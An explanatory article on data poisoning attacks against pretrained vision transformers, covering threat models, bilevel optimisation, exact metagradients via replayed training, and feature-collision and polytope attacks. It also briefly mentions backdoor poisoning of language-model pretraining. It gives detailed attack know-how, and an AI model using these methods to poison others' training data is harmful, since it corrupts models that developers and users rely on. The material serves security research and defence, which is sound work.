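# Data poisoning attacks on large pretrained vision transformers

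## What does it mean to poison a vision transformer?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training examples or adds new ones, so that whoever trains on them (the victim) gets a model that errs in a way the attacker chose. The idea predates modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

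A vision transformer is a type of neural network for images that dates from 2020. Most people who use a large one take a model that somebody else trained on millions or billions of pictures and adapt it to their own task with a much smaller set. Nobody can easily check either set by hand, and an attacker who can tamper with one of them has a way to attack the model.

An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce a loss. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Every training image affects the same parameters, so tampering with pictures of frogs can change how the model classifies a picture of a dog.

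The dog and the frog come from an experiment in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peery, 2023), an undergraduate thesis from the University of Oregon that supplies much of the direct evidence on transformers. The dog photo is from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and the attacker wants the trained model to label it a frog.

### From pixels to tokens

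Before 2020, the usual image model was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so processes neighbouring pixels together at every layer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead adapted the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. A text transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are roughly words. They turned an image into such a sequence by cutting it into equal squares, called patches, and converting each patch into one token.

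A vision transformer divides an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels on a side, and each of the N = HW/P² patches becomes one token. With 16-pixel patches, a 32×32 image yields 4 tokens, a 64×64 image 16, and a 224×224 image 196. Using single pixels as tokens would give 50,176 for the 224×224 image, and the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the number of tokens.

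A 16 × 16-pixel patch in three colours is 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix E to get a vector of length D, the patch embedding. D is 768 in the standard "Base" model and 192 in DeiT-Ti, the model Peery attacked. DeiT-Ti is the smallest model that Touvron, Cord and colleagues built in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020). Because this first step is linear, an attacker who adds a change δ to one patch shifts that patch's embedding by δE. The other patches' embeddings stay the same until the network mixes information between patches in later steps.

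The layers that follow do not otherwise take the order of the patches into account, so the network adds a position embedding to each token, a vector specific to that place in the image. To complete the input, it puts an extra token at the front, the classification token, which starts as a learned vector and contains nothing from the image.

The layers themselves run on attention. From each token the layer computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of one token's query with every token's key, scales the results, and converts them into weights that add up to one. The token then receives the sum of all the values, weighted accordingly. For all tokens at once:

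Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in DeiT-Ti. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in separate "heads" (DeiT-Ti has three), and then passes each token separately through a small two-layer network. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. DeiT-Ti stacks twelve such layers and has about 5 million parameters, compared with 86 million in the Base model.

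A final linear layer predicts the class from the classification token alone. Touvron and colleagues point out that this forces attention to carry information from the patches to that token, because the training signal arrives only at the token, while everything that varies between images is in the patches. A perturbation to the image can therefore change the prediction only through this attention. The classification token attends to five tokens, including itself, in a 32×32 image and to 197 in a 224×224 image, so a result at the smaller size may well not hold at the larger one.

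Some newer models use different sets of tokens. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a model for reading security screenshots, uses the SigLIP encoder, which has no classification token and outputs 729 patch tokens in a 27×27 grid. Others have a few "register" tokens in addition to the classification token. *Beyond Classification* (Banerjee, 2026) discards both kinds to locate dividing cells in tissue images, because the position of each patch matters more for this task than a summary of the image.

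### Pretraining, adaptation and two ways in

A convolutional network is designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples, so it needs many more of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, without strong regularisation, vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. When trained on 14 to 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the convolutional networks. Touvron and colleagues soon got competitive results from ImageNet alone by changing the training recipe. Still, the common practice is to pretrain once on a huge collection and reuse the encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a feature vector.

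Pretraining comes in three main kinds, which differ in what stands in for the right answer:

- **Supervised pretraining** uses class labels. The largest set in the 2020 work, Google's in-house JFT, had 303 million images in 18,000 classes.
- **Image-text pretraining** uses captions. The encoder learns to produce features that match an image with its own caption and not with others. CLIP and SigLIP are the familiar examples, and developers have trained recent encoders of this kind on more than 40 billion pairs.
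- **Self-supervised pretraining** uses the images alone. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a 6.7-billion-parameter encoder this way, partly by having it predict the features of hidden patches, with most of the data selected from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts.

The meaning of poisoning depends on the kind of pretraining. A clean-label attack changes only the images, usually too slightly to notice, and leaves the labels correct. The term doesn't apply to self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. In image-text pretraining, captions take the place of labels.

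The victim then adapts the encoder. In full fine-tuning, the victim replaces the old output layer with one that has an output for each new class, and continues training all the parameters. Peery did this with DeiT-Ti. The option that takes the least compute is to freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its feature vectors. For DeiT-Ti with ten classes, that classifier has 1,930 parameters, compared with about 5 million in the whole model. This is also done in security settings. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares frozen encoders by how well a linear classifier on top can detect someone holding a photo or mask up to a face-recognition camera. It is also common to train a somewhat larger head. In one set of experiments, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trains about 2.1 million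 parameters on top of the frozen DINOv3 encoder.

Light adapters lie between the two. The victim keeps the original weights fixed but trains small additional pieces inside the network, such as a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to an original weight matrix. The features can change, but only as much as these pieces allow.

Developers of models that combine images and language also have to choose whether to freeze or train the encoder, and there is no settled answer. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as mixed, but reports that training the encoder greatly improved its own results on multimodal tasks.

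Poison can enter through the pretraining data or the adaptation data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate threats, and they do behave differently. If the attacker reaches only the adaptation data and the victim has frozen the encoder, the attacker can't change the feature vector of a dog photo and can only shift the boundary between "dog" and "frog" until that vector falls on the wrong side. Under full fine-tuning, both the vector and the boundary can move. Poison in the pretraining data can reach more victims, because everyone who downloads the encoder inherits its effects, but the attacker doesn't control what they train on next. Peery studied poisoning of the adaptation data, considering it the most likely and credible target.

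The division is less clear for some of the newest models. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes designs, including Gemma 4, that project patches directly into the language model. These designs have no separate vision encoder to freeze, so the first route of attack is the training data of the whole model.

### Four attacks on one dog photo

In **targeted poisoning**, the attacker wants the trained model to label one particular dog photo "frog" and behave normally on everything else. The attacker never alters the dog photo. Targeted poisoning is trivial if the attacker controls the labels, because they can add several copies of the dog photo labelled "frog" to the training data. NIST gives this as the reason researchers mostly study the clean-label form, in which the attacker has to use correctly labelled photos of real frogs and add a faint computed pattern to their pixels.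 (Peery's thesis is inconsistent here. One passage draws the poison from the dogs, but the formal definition selects images that already have the attacker's chosen label, which makes them frogs.) The victim is unlikely to notice the attack from the usual statistics. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one wrong answer changes measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

An attacker who uses **indiscriminate poisoning** wants to make the model worse overall and does not care which inputs it gets wrong, or whether it mistakes a dog for a frog or a truck. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that such an attacker typically needs broader access to the data because the damage has to cover the whole range of inputs, whereas a few well-chosen samples can be enough to change the model's prediction for one input. Indiscriminate poisoning is also easier to detect,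 since routine tests reveal a large drop in accuracy.

A **backdoor** relies on a trigger, a small pattern such as a coloured square. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and, in the simplest version, labels them all "frog". The trained model labels an ordinary dog photo correctly, but labels the same photo "frog" once someone adds the square. Goldblum and colleagues recount the best-known demonstration, in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. There are also clean-label backdoors. Unlike in the dog-photo attack, the attacker can use the trigger on any picture, but must add it to the picture at test time.

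To make a test-time **adversarial example**, the attacker leaves the training data alone and computes a slight change to the dog photo itself that makes the finished model answer "frog". Peery illustrates the difference from poisoning with a door that opens by face recognition. An intruder using an adversarial example has to give the system an altered picture of their own face, while one who poisons the training data alters pictures of *other people* and then presents an unaltered face.

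Papers differ on whether backdoors count as targeted attacks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate categories, as NIST does, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. A success rate for "targeted" poisoning may therefore refer to either, and the reader has to check whether the test images contained a trigger.

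### What the attacker may change

Peery writes a poisoned image as

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + mᵢδᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

where xᵢ is the original, δᵢ the perturbation added to its colour values, and mᵢ a patch mask, a map of ones and zeros that switches the perturbation off outside the chosen patches. Three limits apply.

The first, n, is the number of images the attacker may alter. The poison budget is n as a share of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a budget of 1% is 500 images. All 500 come from one class. If that class is frogs, which has 5,000 training images, the attacker alters one in ten of them.

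The perturbation bound ε limits how far any colour value may move on the scale of 0 to 255. At ε = 32, the setting in the dog-and-frog experiment, a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 68 to 132. Formally, the bound is ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value in the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that any number of pixels may change, each by up to the limit.

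The thesis wrongly describes the ℓ∞ norm as a sum of absolute values. Under that definition, a limit of 32 would let the attacker change at most 32 of the 3,072 colour values in a 32×32 image by one step each. The procedure in the thesis clamps perturbations to an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, so the error appears to be in the wording and not in the experiments.

A limit of 32 allows every pixel to change by up to an eighth of its full range. Goldblum and colleagues list the size of such changes among the field's open problems. Many published attacks allow changes so large that the poisoned images look corrupted, which undercuts the claim that a person checking the data would accept them.

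The third limit, k, is the number of patches the attacker may alter in each image, and it is meaningful only relative to the total number of patches. One patch is a quarter of a 32×32 image but about half a percent of a 224×224 one. With k = 8 on a 64×64 image, the attacker controls half the image, or 6,144 of its 12,288 colour values. The limits on n and ε reflect what an attacker could access and do undetected. Peery added k to reduce the computation needed to create the poison, so a real attacker could ignore it.

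### What the attacker may know

NIST sorts attackers into white-box (full knowledge of the training data, architecture and training settings), black-box (little or none) and a grey area between. Peery's attacker is close to white-box. It knows the victim's architecture, pretrained starting weights, training procedure and entire clean training set. The only unknowns are the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images.

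An attacker can plausibly know the victim's pretrained weights, because developers publish them and many victims start from the same few files. Knowing the victim's whole training set is a much stronger assumption, and Goldblum and colleagues note that existing attacks of this kind tend to rely on it implicitly. They also cite a benchmark in which many attacks did worse than originally reported once the victim's architecture, optimiser or data augmentation differed from the original experiment. An attack that succeeds under Peery's conditions may therefore not work for a less informed attacker, though one that fails under them is unlikely to do better with less information.

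Even this well-informed attacker lacks the victim's finished model, which does not exist when the poison has to be ready. The attacker instead trains a surrogate model and computes the perturbations on it, hoping they will still work after the victim's training run. Because the poison's effect depends on that future run, poisoning is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

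## Why can the best poison not be computed exactly?

The bilevel problem behind the dog-and-frog attack takes two lines to write down. Let δ stand for all the perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ together and θ for the model's parameters. The attacker wants to

minimise A(θ*(δ)) over all δ with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ*(δ) minimises L(θ, δ) over θ.

L is the victim's training loss, averaged over the whole training set. That set includes the n poisoned images, xᵢ + mᵢδᵢ, with their correct labels, so L depends on δ as well as on θ. Minimising L over θ gives the victim's model, θ*(δ). A, the attacker's loss, is that model's loss on the unaltered dog photo with "frog" as the label. It is small when the model assigns a high probability to "frog" for that photo.

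The perturbations δ affect A only through θ*. To find θ* for a single choice of δ, the attacker has to train a model.

Indiscriminate poisoning has the same form. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) maximise the model's loss on a set of clean held-out images. To cause particular mistakes, they instead give those images the labels the attacker wants and minimise the loss. The dog photo example is the same problem with only one held-out image.

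With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, δ has 500 × 3,072 = 1,536,000 entries, and at ε = 32 each can take up to 65 values, which makes too many combinations to try. Even finding out which way to nudge each entry would take about 1.5 million training runs if the attacker nudged them one at a time and retrained. The metagradient, which is the gradient of A with respect to δ taken through the whole of training, gives all these directions at once. The attacker can train a surrogate model, use the metagradient to shift every colour value slightly in the direction that lowers A, clamp any change that exceeds the perturbation bound, and train again.

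This search stops at a poison that no small change improves. Because A is not a convex function of δ, a very different poison might be better, and the search would not reveal it. Even with an exact metagradient, the search may therefore miss the best poison. Until recently, nobody attacking a neural network could compute an exact metagradient at any useful scale.

### Differentiating the finished model

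The older way to get a metagradient looks only at the end of training. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero:

∇θL(θ*(δ), δ) = 0

If the attacker changes δ a little, θ* must move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to δ gives

H · dθ*/dδ + ∂²L/∂θ∂δ = 0, and so dθ*/dδ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂δ.

H is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of L with respect to every pair of parameters. It describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂δ describes how a change to one colour value alters the training gradient. By the chain rule, the metagradient is then

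∇δA = −(∂²L/∂θ∂δ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θA.

The implicit function theorem justifies this step as long as H has an inverse.

A model with a single parameter, θ, is enough to check the formula. Suppose training fits θ to M data points by minimising the average of ½(θ − xᵢ)². The minimum is the mean of the points, so moving one point by δ moves θ* by δ/M. The formula also gives a factor of 1/M, since H is 1 and the mixed derivative is −1/M.

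Muñoz-González and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2012, against support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Their training problem is convex, so any minimum that training finds is the global one, and the zero-gradient condition describes it precisely. Others extended the method to ridge regression and related linear models. Even for these models, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly, but following it leads only to a local optimum.

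The formula is impractical for large models because it requires inverting the Hessian. For a model with p parameters, Muñoz-González and colleagues put the memory needed to store the Hessian on the order of p² and the time needed to invert it on the order of p³. The Base vision transformer has 86 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, which take up about 30 petabytes at 4 bytes each. Inverting it would take around 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 20 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

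The attacker doesn't need to store all 30 petabytes of H, so its size is not the decisive obstacle. The formula only requires the vector v that solves Hv = ∇θA. An iterative method called conjugate gradients can find v by multiplying H with one vector at a time, and each product takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient.

The conditions of the theorem are harder to get around. The theorem requires training to have reached a point where the gradient is numerically close to zero, but people usually stop training neural networks long before that. The Hessian must also be invertible. Adding the same constant to all ten class scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so without further measures, even the last layer of a classifier has directions in which the loss is flat. Deep networks can have many more flat directions, and some in which the loss curves downwards.

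The method does work for a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, because the training loss is convex and a little weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) makes the Hessian invertible. With DeiT-Ti and ten classes, the Hessian takes only about 15 megabytes. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, Koh and Liang attacked a deep network this way in 2017 by holding every layer but the last fixed. If the victim also trains the other layers, the gradient computed this way no longer describes the victim's training.

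Some researchers keep the formula but approximate the Hessian, H. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses KFAC, which replaces H with products of much smaller matrices that are quick to invert. Its poisoning test used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

### Differentiating every training step

The alternative drops the assumption that training has converged and treats it as what it is, a long chain of updates. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, one update is

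θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇θL(θₜ, δ).

Each update is a differentiable function of the previous parameters and of the images. Differentiating it gives

dθₜ₊₁/dδ = (I − ηHₜ) · dθₜ/dδ − η · ∂²Lₜ/∂θ∂δ,

where Hₜ and the mixed derivative belong to step t, and I is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of the poison on this update. The term before it carries forward the effect of all earlier updates, stretched or shrunk by the curvature of the loss.

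Running this recursion forwards would mean carrying a table with one row per parameter and one column per colour value. That comes to about 130 trillion numbers for the Base model and 500 CIFAR-10 images. Running it backwards needs only one vector, a, with one entry per parameter. The attacker starts from aₜ = ∇θA at the final step, t = T, and works down:

1. Add −η(∂²Lₜ/∂θ∂δ)ᵀaₜ₊₁ to the running total for the metagradient.
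2. Set aₜ = (I − ηHₜ)aₜ₊₁ and move to the step before.

At t = 0 the total is the exact metagradient of that training run, whether or not the run converged. In the one-parameter example, T updates move θ by (1 − (1 − η)ᵀ)/M for each unit of δ. With η = 0.1 and T = 10, that is 65% of the 1/M that the implicit formula gives. The implicit formula would therefore overstate the poison's effect on a victim who stops after ten steps, and the two answers agree only once training has run long enough.

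The backward pass needs θₜ at every step, in reverse order, but training normally discards these values. Most people train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that also keeps two running averages for each parameter. Each step's state is therefore three numbers per parameter, or about 1 GB for the Base model, so saving 10,000 steps takes about 10 TB.

| Model being trained | Parameters | Full Hessian | One Adam state | 10,000 states |
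|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DeiT-Ti features | 1,930 | 15 MB | 23 kB | 0.2 GB |
| DeiT-Ti, all parameters | about 5 million | 100 TB | 60 MB | 0.6 TB |
| Base vision transformer, all parameters | 86 million | 30 PB | 1 GB | 10 TB |

Ten terabytes fit on a few hard disks, so storage is inconvenient but feasible for one fine-tuning run of a model this size. However, the attacker repeats the calculation every time the poison changes, and the storage required grows with both the size of the model and the length of training.

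### Running training in reverse

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to avoid storing the parameters from every training step by reconstructing them during the backward pass. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, starts from the trained parameters and undoes the updates one by one, so only the current state is in memory. It also lets the attacker stop the surrogate's training early. Their spam, malware and digit experiments used 60 to 200 steps.

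They say that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced exactly backwards, but their algorithm does this only approximately. The forward update subtracts the gradient at θₜ. The reverse update doesn't yet know θₜ, so it adds the gradient at θₜ₊₁ instead. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl and each forward step covers a tenth of the distance to the bottom. A forward step multiplies the distance by 0.9 and a reverse step multiplies it by 1.1, so the two together multiply it by 0.99. After 100 steps in each direction, the parameters are at 37% of their original distance from the bottom. Gradient descent with momentum has an exact inverse in exact arithmetic, but each reverse step divides by the momentum coefficient. At the common value of 0.9, rounding errors can grow about 38,000-fold in 100 steps.

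The method worked well enough on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned spam filters trained on only 100 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of a linear classifier. In another attack, meant to make the classifier read 8s as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. The poison started as copies of training examples, given the wrong label, and the labels stayed wrong, so these were not clean-label attacks.

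They also tested the attack once on a deep network, a convolutional model with more than 450,000 parameters that classified the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 raised its error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the error of a linear classifier rose from 2% to 4.3%. Poison computed on the linear classifier had no effect on the deep network, and poison computed on the deep network harmed the linear classifier no more than random wrong labels did.

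Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that deep networks are more resilient. But the gradients may instead have been too weak or too noisy to change the images in a useful way. That would also explain why the poison computed against the deep network was visually indistinguishable from the digits it started from, whereas the poison against the linear classifier had visibly changed. A single proof-of-concept with a budget of 1% can't distinguish between the two explanations.

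Attacks on simpler models still use gradients computed through the training process. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), for example, uses them to poison regression models.

### Replaying training in pieces

Another way to recover an old state is to save a few states and rerun training from the nearest one. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe an algorithm called REPLAY, which they had published with others in March 2025, that does this economically. With 10,000 training steps and a branching factor k of 10, it works like this:

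1. Train the surrogate once and save its state every 1,000 steps.
2. Load the state from step 9,000 and rerun the last 1,000 steps, saving every 100.
3. Load the state from step 9,900 and rerun the last 100 steps, saving every 10.
4. Load the state from step 9,990 and rerun the last ten steps, saving all of them.
5. Differentiate backwards through those ten steps and discard their states. Then load the state from step 9,980 and continue in the same way down to step 0.

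At any moment the attacker stores about 40 states, ten at each of four levels. For the Base model under Adam, that is about 41 GB instead of 10 TB. Every step runs once in the original training, once at each of the three finer levels, and once more when the algorithm differentiates it, so one metagradient takes about as much compute as five training runs. In general, with k states per level and T training steps, the method stores on the order of k·logₖ(T) states and requires the compute of 1 + logₖ(T) training runs. An attacker with more memory can choose k = 100, which raises storage to about 200 states and reduces the compute to three runs.

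The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, with the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers. If they do, the only error in the result is rounding. Ilyas and Engstrom report that this takes as much compute as three to five training runs. For ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, it took 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, an attack that updated its poison 100 times would take about 25 hours.

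Ilyas and Engstrom used REPLAY to attribute predictions to training data rather than to poison models, but their experiments are also a good test of the gradients. They removed random subsets of the training set, retrained, and compared the new loss on a test example with the loss they had predicted from the metagradient. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96. Existing approximate methods, including EK-FAC, a refinement of the KFAC approximation, reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned through small adapters, the correlation was 0.97, while the approximations did no better than guessing. An attacker relying on an approximate gradient may therefore predict the poison's effect poorly.

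Model size is no longer the main limit, at least for fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom also computed metagradients through the fine-tuning of a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, a language model larger than the Base vision transformer. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) worked with a 92-million-parameter language model. They wanted to explain many predictions without replaying training for each one, so they used the fact that a single replay can return the metagradient of any weighted sum of test losses. The objective in indiscriminate poisoning is already a sum over test images, so adding more images requires no more replays.

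An attacker who uses exact metagradients to poison a large encoder's pretraining data needs several complete pretraining runs for each update of the poison, and few besides the developer could afford even one run.

### When the exact gradient is useless

A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, but the attacker wants to change many colour values at once, each by up to 32 levels. The gradient helps only if it stays roughly the same over changes that large, and in ordinary neural network training it often doesn't.

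Each step of the recursion multiplies the effect of earlier changes by (I − ηHₜ). In directions where the loss curves downwards, that factor is greater than one. A factor of 1.001 per step grows to about 22,000 over 10,000 steps, so a tiny change to an early batch can send training to a different solution. The final loss is then a jagged function of the size of the change. The metagradient correctly gives the slope at the attacker's current poison, but not the broader trend in the loss.

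Ilyas and Engstrom call training "metasmooth" when small changes to the weight given to each training example cause only small changes in the metagradient. One can test for this by giving one training image slightly more weight, then doubling the extra weight, and checking whether the effect on the final model roughly doubles. They note that many standard training routines are not metasmooth, and argue that for those no simple method of the usual kind can predict the effect of changing the data.

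The remedy is to change the training recipe. Adam, for instance, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. Ilyas and Engstrom's version has a small constant inside the root, which keeps the slope finite. They say researchers have found smooth variants for language models, ordinary image classifiers and CLIP, but finding one can take work. As a shortcut, they suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, which was enough to make the rest of training smooth.

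That shortcut matters for pretrained models, because a victim who fine-tunes one starts well past the first few hundred steps. Fine-tuning may therefore be smooth without any special recipe, which would favour the attacker, though Ilyas and Engstrom did not test a vision transformer. Even when training is smooth, the metagradient is less accurate for larger changes to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect with 1% of the data removed and noticeably worse with 20%, so an attacker making large changes has to recompute the metagradient many times.

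The REPLAY paper combined exact gradients with smooth training in an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10. The attack lowered the trained classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack in the comparison had lowered it only to 91%. This is the best evidence that part of the resilience researchers had seen in deep networks came from attackers using poor gradients.

It is weaker evidence about the dog photo, because an attack may succeed by causing errors across thousands of images without controlling the model's answer for any particular one.

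### The run the attacker cannot see

REPLAY removes the memory problem and smooth training makes the gradient usable, but the attacker still does not know which training run the victim will carry out. A metagradient is computed for one run, with one set of starting weights and one order of the images. The victim will use different random numbers and get a somewhat different model from the same data.

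Ilyas and Engstrom split the squared error of any prediction about a trained model into two parts. The first is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over all random seeds, which a better method can shrink. The second is the variance of the outcome from seed to seed, which no method can reduce because the data alone does not determine the outcome. Their correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 come from experiments that fix the seed, which sets this variance to zero. Chen and colleagues also fix the seed, which an attacker can't do.

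The attacker can instead optimize the poison's average effect over several random seeds, by computing a metagradient for each seed and updating the poison with their mean. This multiplies the computation by the number of seeds. With ten seeds, 100 updates of the poison and five training runs per metagradient, the attack takes 5,000 training runs. Even then, the poison that is best on average may fail on the particular model the victim trains.

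The seed matters more when the victim pretrains from scratch, because all the starting weights are then random. In Peery's setting, the attacker already has the starting weights, so little is random except the new output layer and the order of the images. The seed should also be a bigger problem for targeted poisoning than for the CIFAR-10 attack above, because the answer on one dog photo is likely to vary more between runs than average accuracy over 10,000 test images.

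There is some evidence that images computed with metagradients can still work in a different training run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes canaries, which are training images that auditors add to a dataset to measure how much a model leaks about its training examples. The canaries were computed using ordinary training of a small ResNet, but they also outperformed standard canaries on larger Wide ResNets trained with added noise to protect privacy. However, a canary only has to leave a detectable trace of itself, while a poisoned image has to change how the model labels a different image.

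The closest work on transformers concerns text. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that GPT-2 acquired a chosen property after training on the paraphrases. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so they computed the metagradient with respect to the weight given to each paraphrase in training and used it as a reward for the paraphrasing model. In one experiment, training on the paraphrases raised and lowered the values in a corner of GPT-2's output weights, and the pattern of these changes formed a working QR code.

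Thrush and colleagues also tested whether it helps to differentiate through all of training. The task was to draw the number 67 in a 6 × 7 block of GPT-2's weights over 96 training steps. Only metagradients through all 96 steps produced a perfect image, and only on a second attempt with different articles. Metagradients through eight steps or one did worse, although they describe the overall relationship between the number of steps and performance as weak. The choice of optimiser mattered more. The method failed when they calculated the metagradient with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. For their larger target model, from the Llama 3.2 family, they had the resources to differentiate through only one step.

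No one appears to have published a metagradient attack on a vision transformer as of December 2026. A vision transformer's layers closely resemble those of GPT-2, and pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so the calculation should be feasible. However, each update would still require several training runs, and the metagradient would be computed for a run that the victim will not repeat. Even recent attacks on transformers often use methods that need less computation. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses gradient matching to poison the pretraining data of language models. It looks for training text whose gradient resembles the one that would teach the model the attacker's secret response.

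## What do attackers compute instead?

An exact metagradient takes a lot of computation because it follows the victim's training from the first step to the last. Most published attacks leave out nearly all of that run. Feature collision works on the encoder's output and ignores training, MetaPoison follows two training steps, and gradient matching uses only the direction of a single step. Leaving out more of the run saves computation but requires the attacker to assume more about how the victim trains.

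### Colliding in feature space

If a frog photo and the dog photo have nearly the same feature vector, a linear classifier on a frozen encoder can hardly label them differently. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack. Write φ(x) for the feature vector of an image x, t for the dog photo and b for an ordinary frog photo. The poison is the image x that minimises

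‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's feature vector towards that of the dog photo. The second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance. The algorithm starts from the frog photo and repeats two steps:

1. Move the pixels a little in the direction that reduces the first term, giving x̂ = x − λ∇‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖².
2. Pull the result back towards the frog with a weighted average, x = (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ).

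The poisoned image still looks like a frog and carries the correct label. When the victim trains the classifier, the decision boundary turns until the poisoned image falls on the frog side, and the dog photo usually ends up on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a frozen Inception-v3, a convolutional network, with a linear classifier that separated ImageNet dogs from fish. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones and repeated the experiment for each of 1,099 test images. All 1,099 attacks succeeded. On average, accuracy on the other test images fell by 0.2 percentage points and the classifier's boundary turned by 23 degrees. Every attack also succeeded when they limited the change in each colour value to 2 levels out of 255.

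The classifier in this experiment had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not possible in general. If a victim trains DeiT-Ti's 1,930-parameter classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier might well misclassify the single poisoned frog image and still classify the dog photo correctly.

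The attack becomes much weaker when the victim trains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10, using a frog as the poison and an airplane as the target. Training changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog's feature vector moved back among the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed where it was and the decision boundary hardly moved. To counter this, they blended a copy of the target into each poison at 30% opacity and used about 50 poisons, which raised the success rate to as much as 60%. However, blending at 30% can change a colour value by up to 76 levels, far more than the ε = 8 or 16 that later attacks allow.

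Feature collision also tends to fail when the victim's encoder differs from the one the attacker used. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by computing several poisons on several surrogate encoders. The aim is for the dog photo's feature vector to lie in the convex hull of the poisons' feature vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A linear classifier that labels every poison "frog" must also label everything in that region "frog".

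The trouble is that this search stops improving as soon as the dog photo is just inside the region, where a slightly different encoder can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, put it in the middle instead. With k poisons p₁, …, pₖ, they make

φ(t) ≈ (φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₖ)) / k.

If the two sides are equal, a linear classifier's score for the dog photo is the average of its scores for the poisons. Fixing every weight at 1/k also makes the attack much faster, because the older method spends most of its time searching for the best weight for each poison. Computing ten poisons took 7 minutes instead of 603.

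Aghakhani and colleagues also aimed the poison at several photos of the same object at once. Victim models with frozen encoders then misclassified about half of the other photos of that object, which the attacker had not used. This makes the attack more realistic, since an attacker can rarely predict the exact picture a camera will take.

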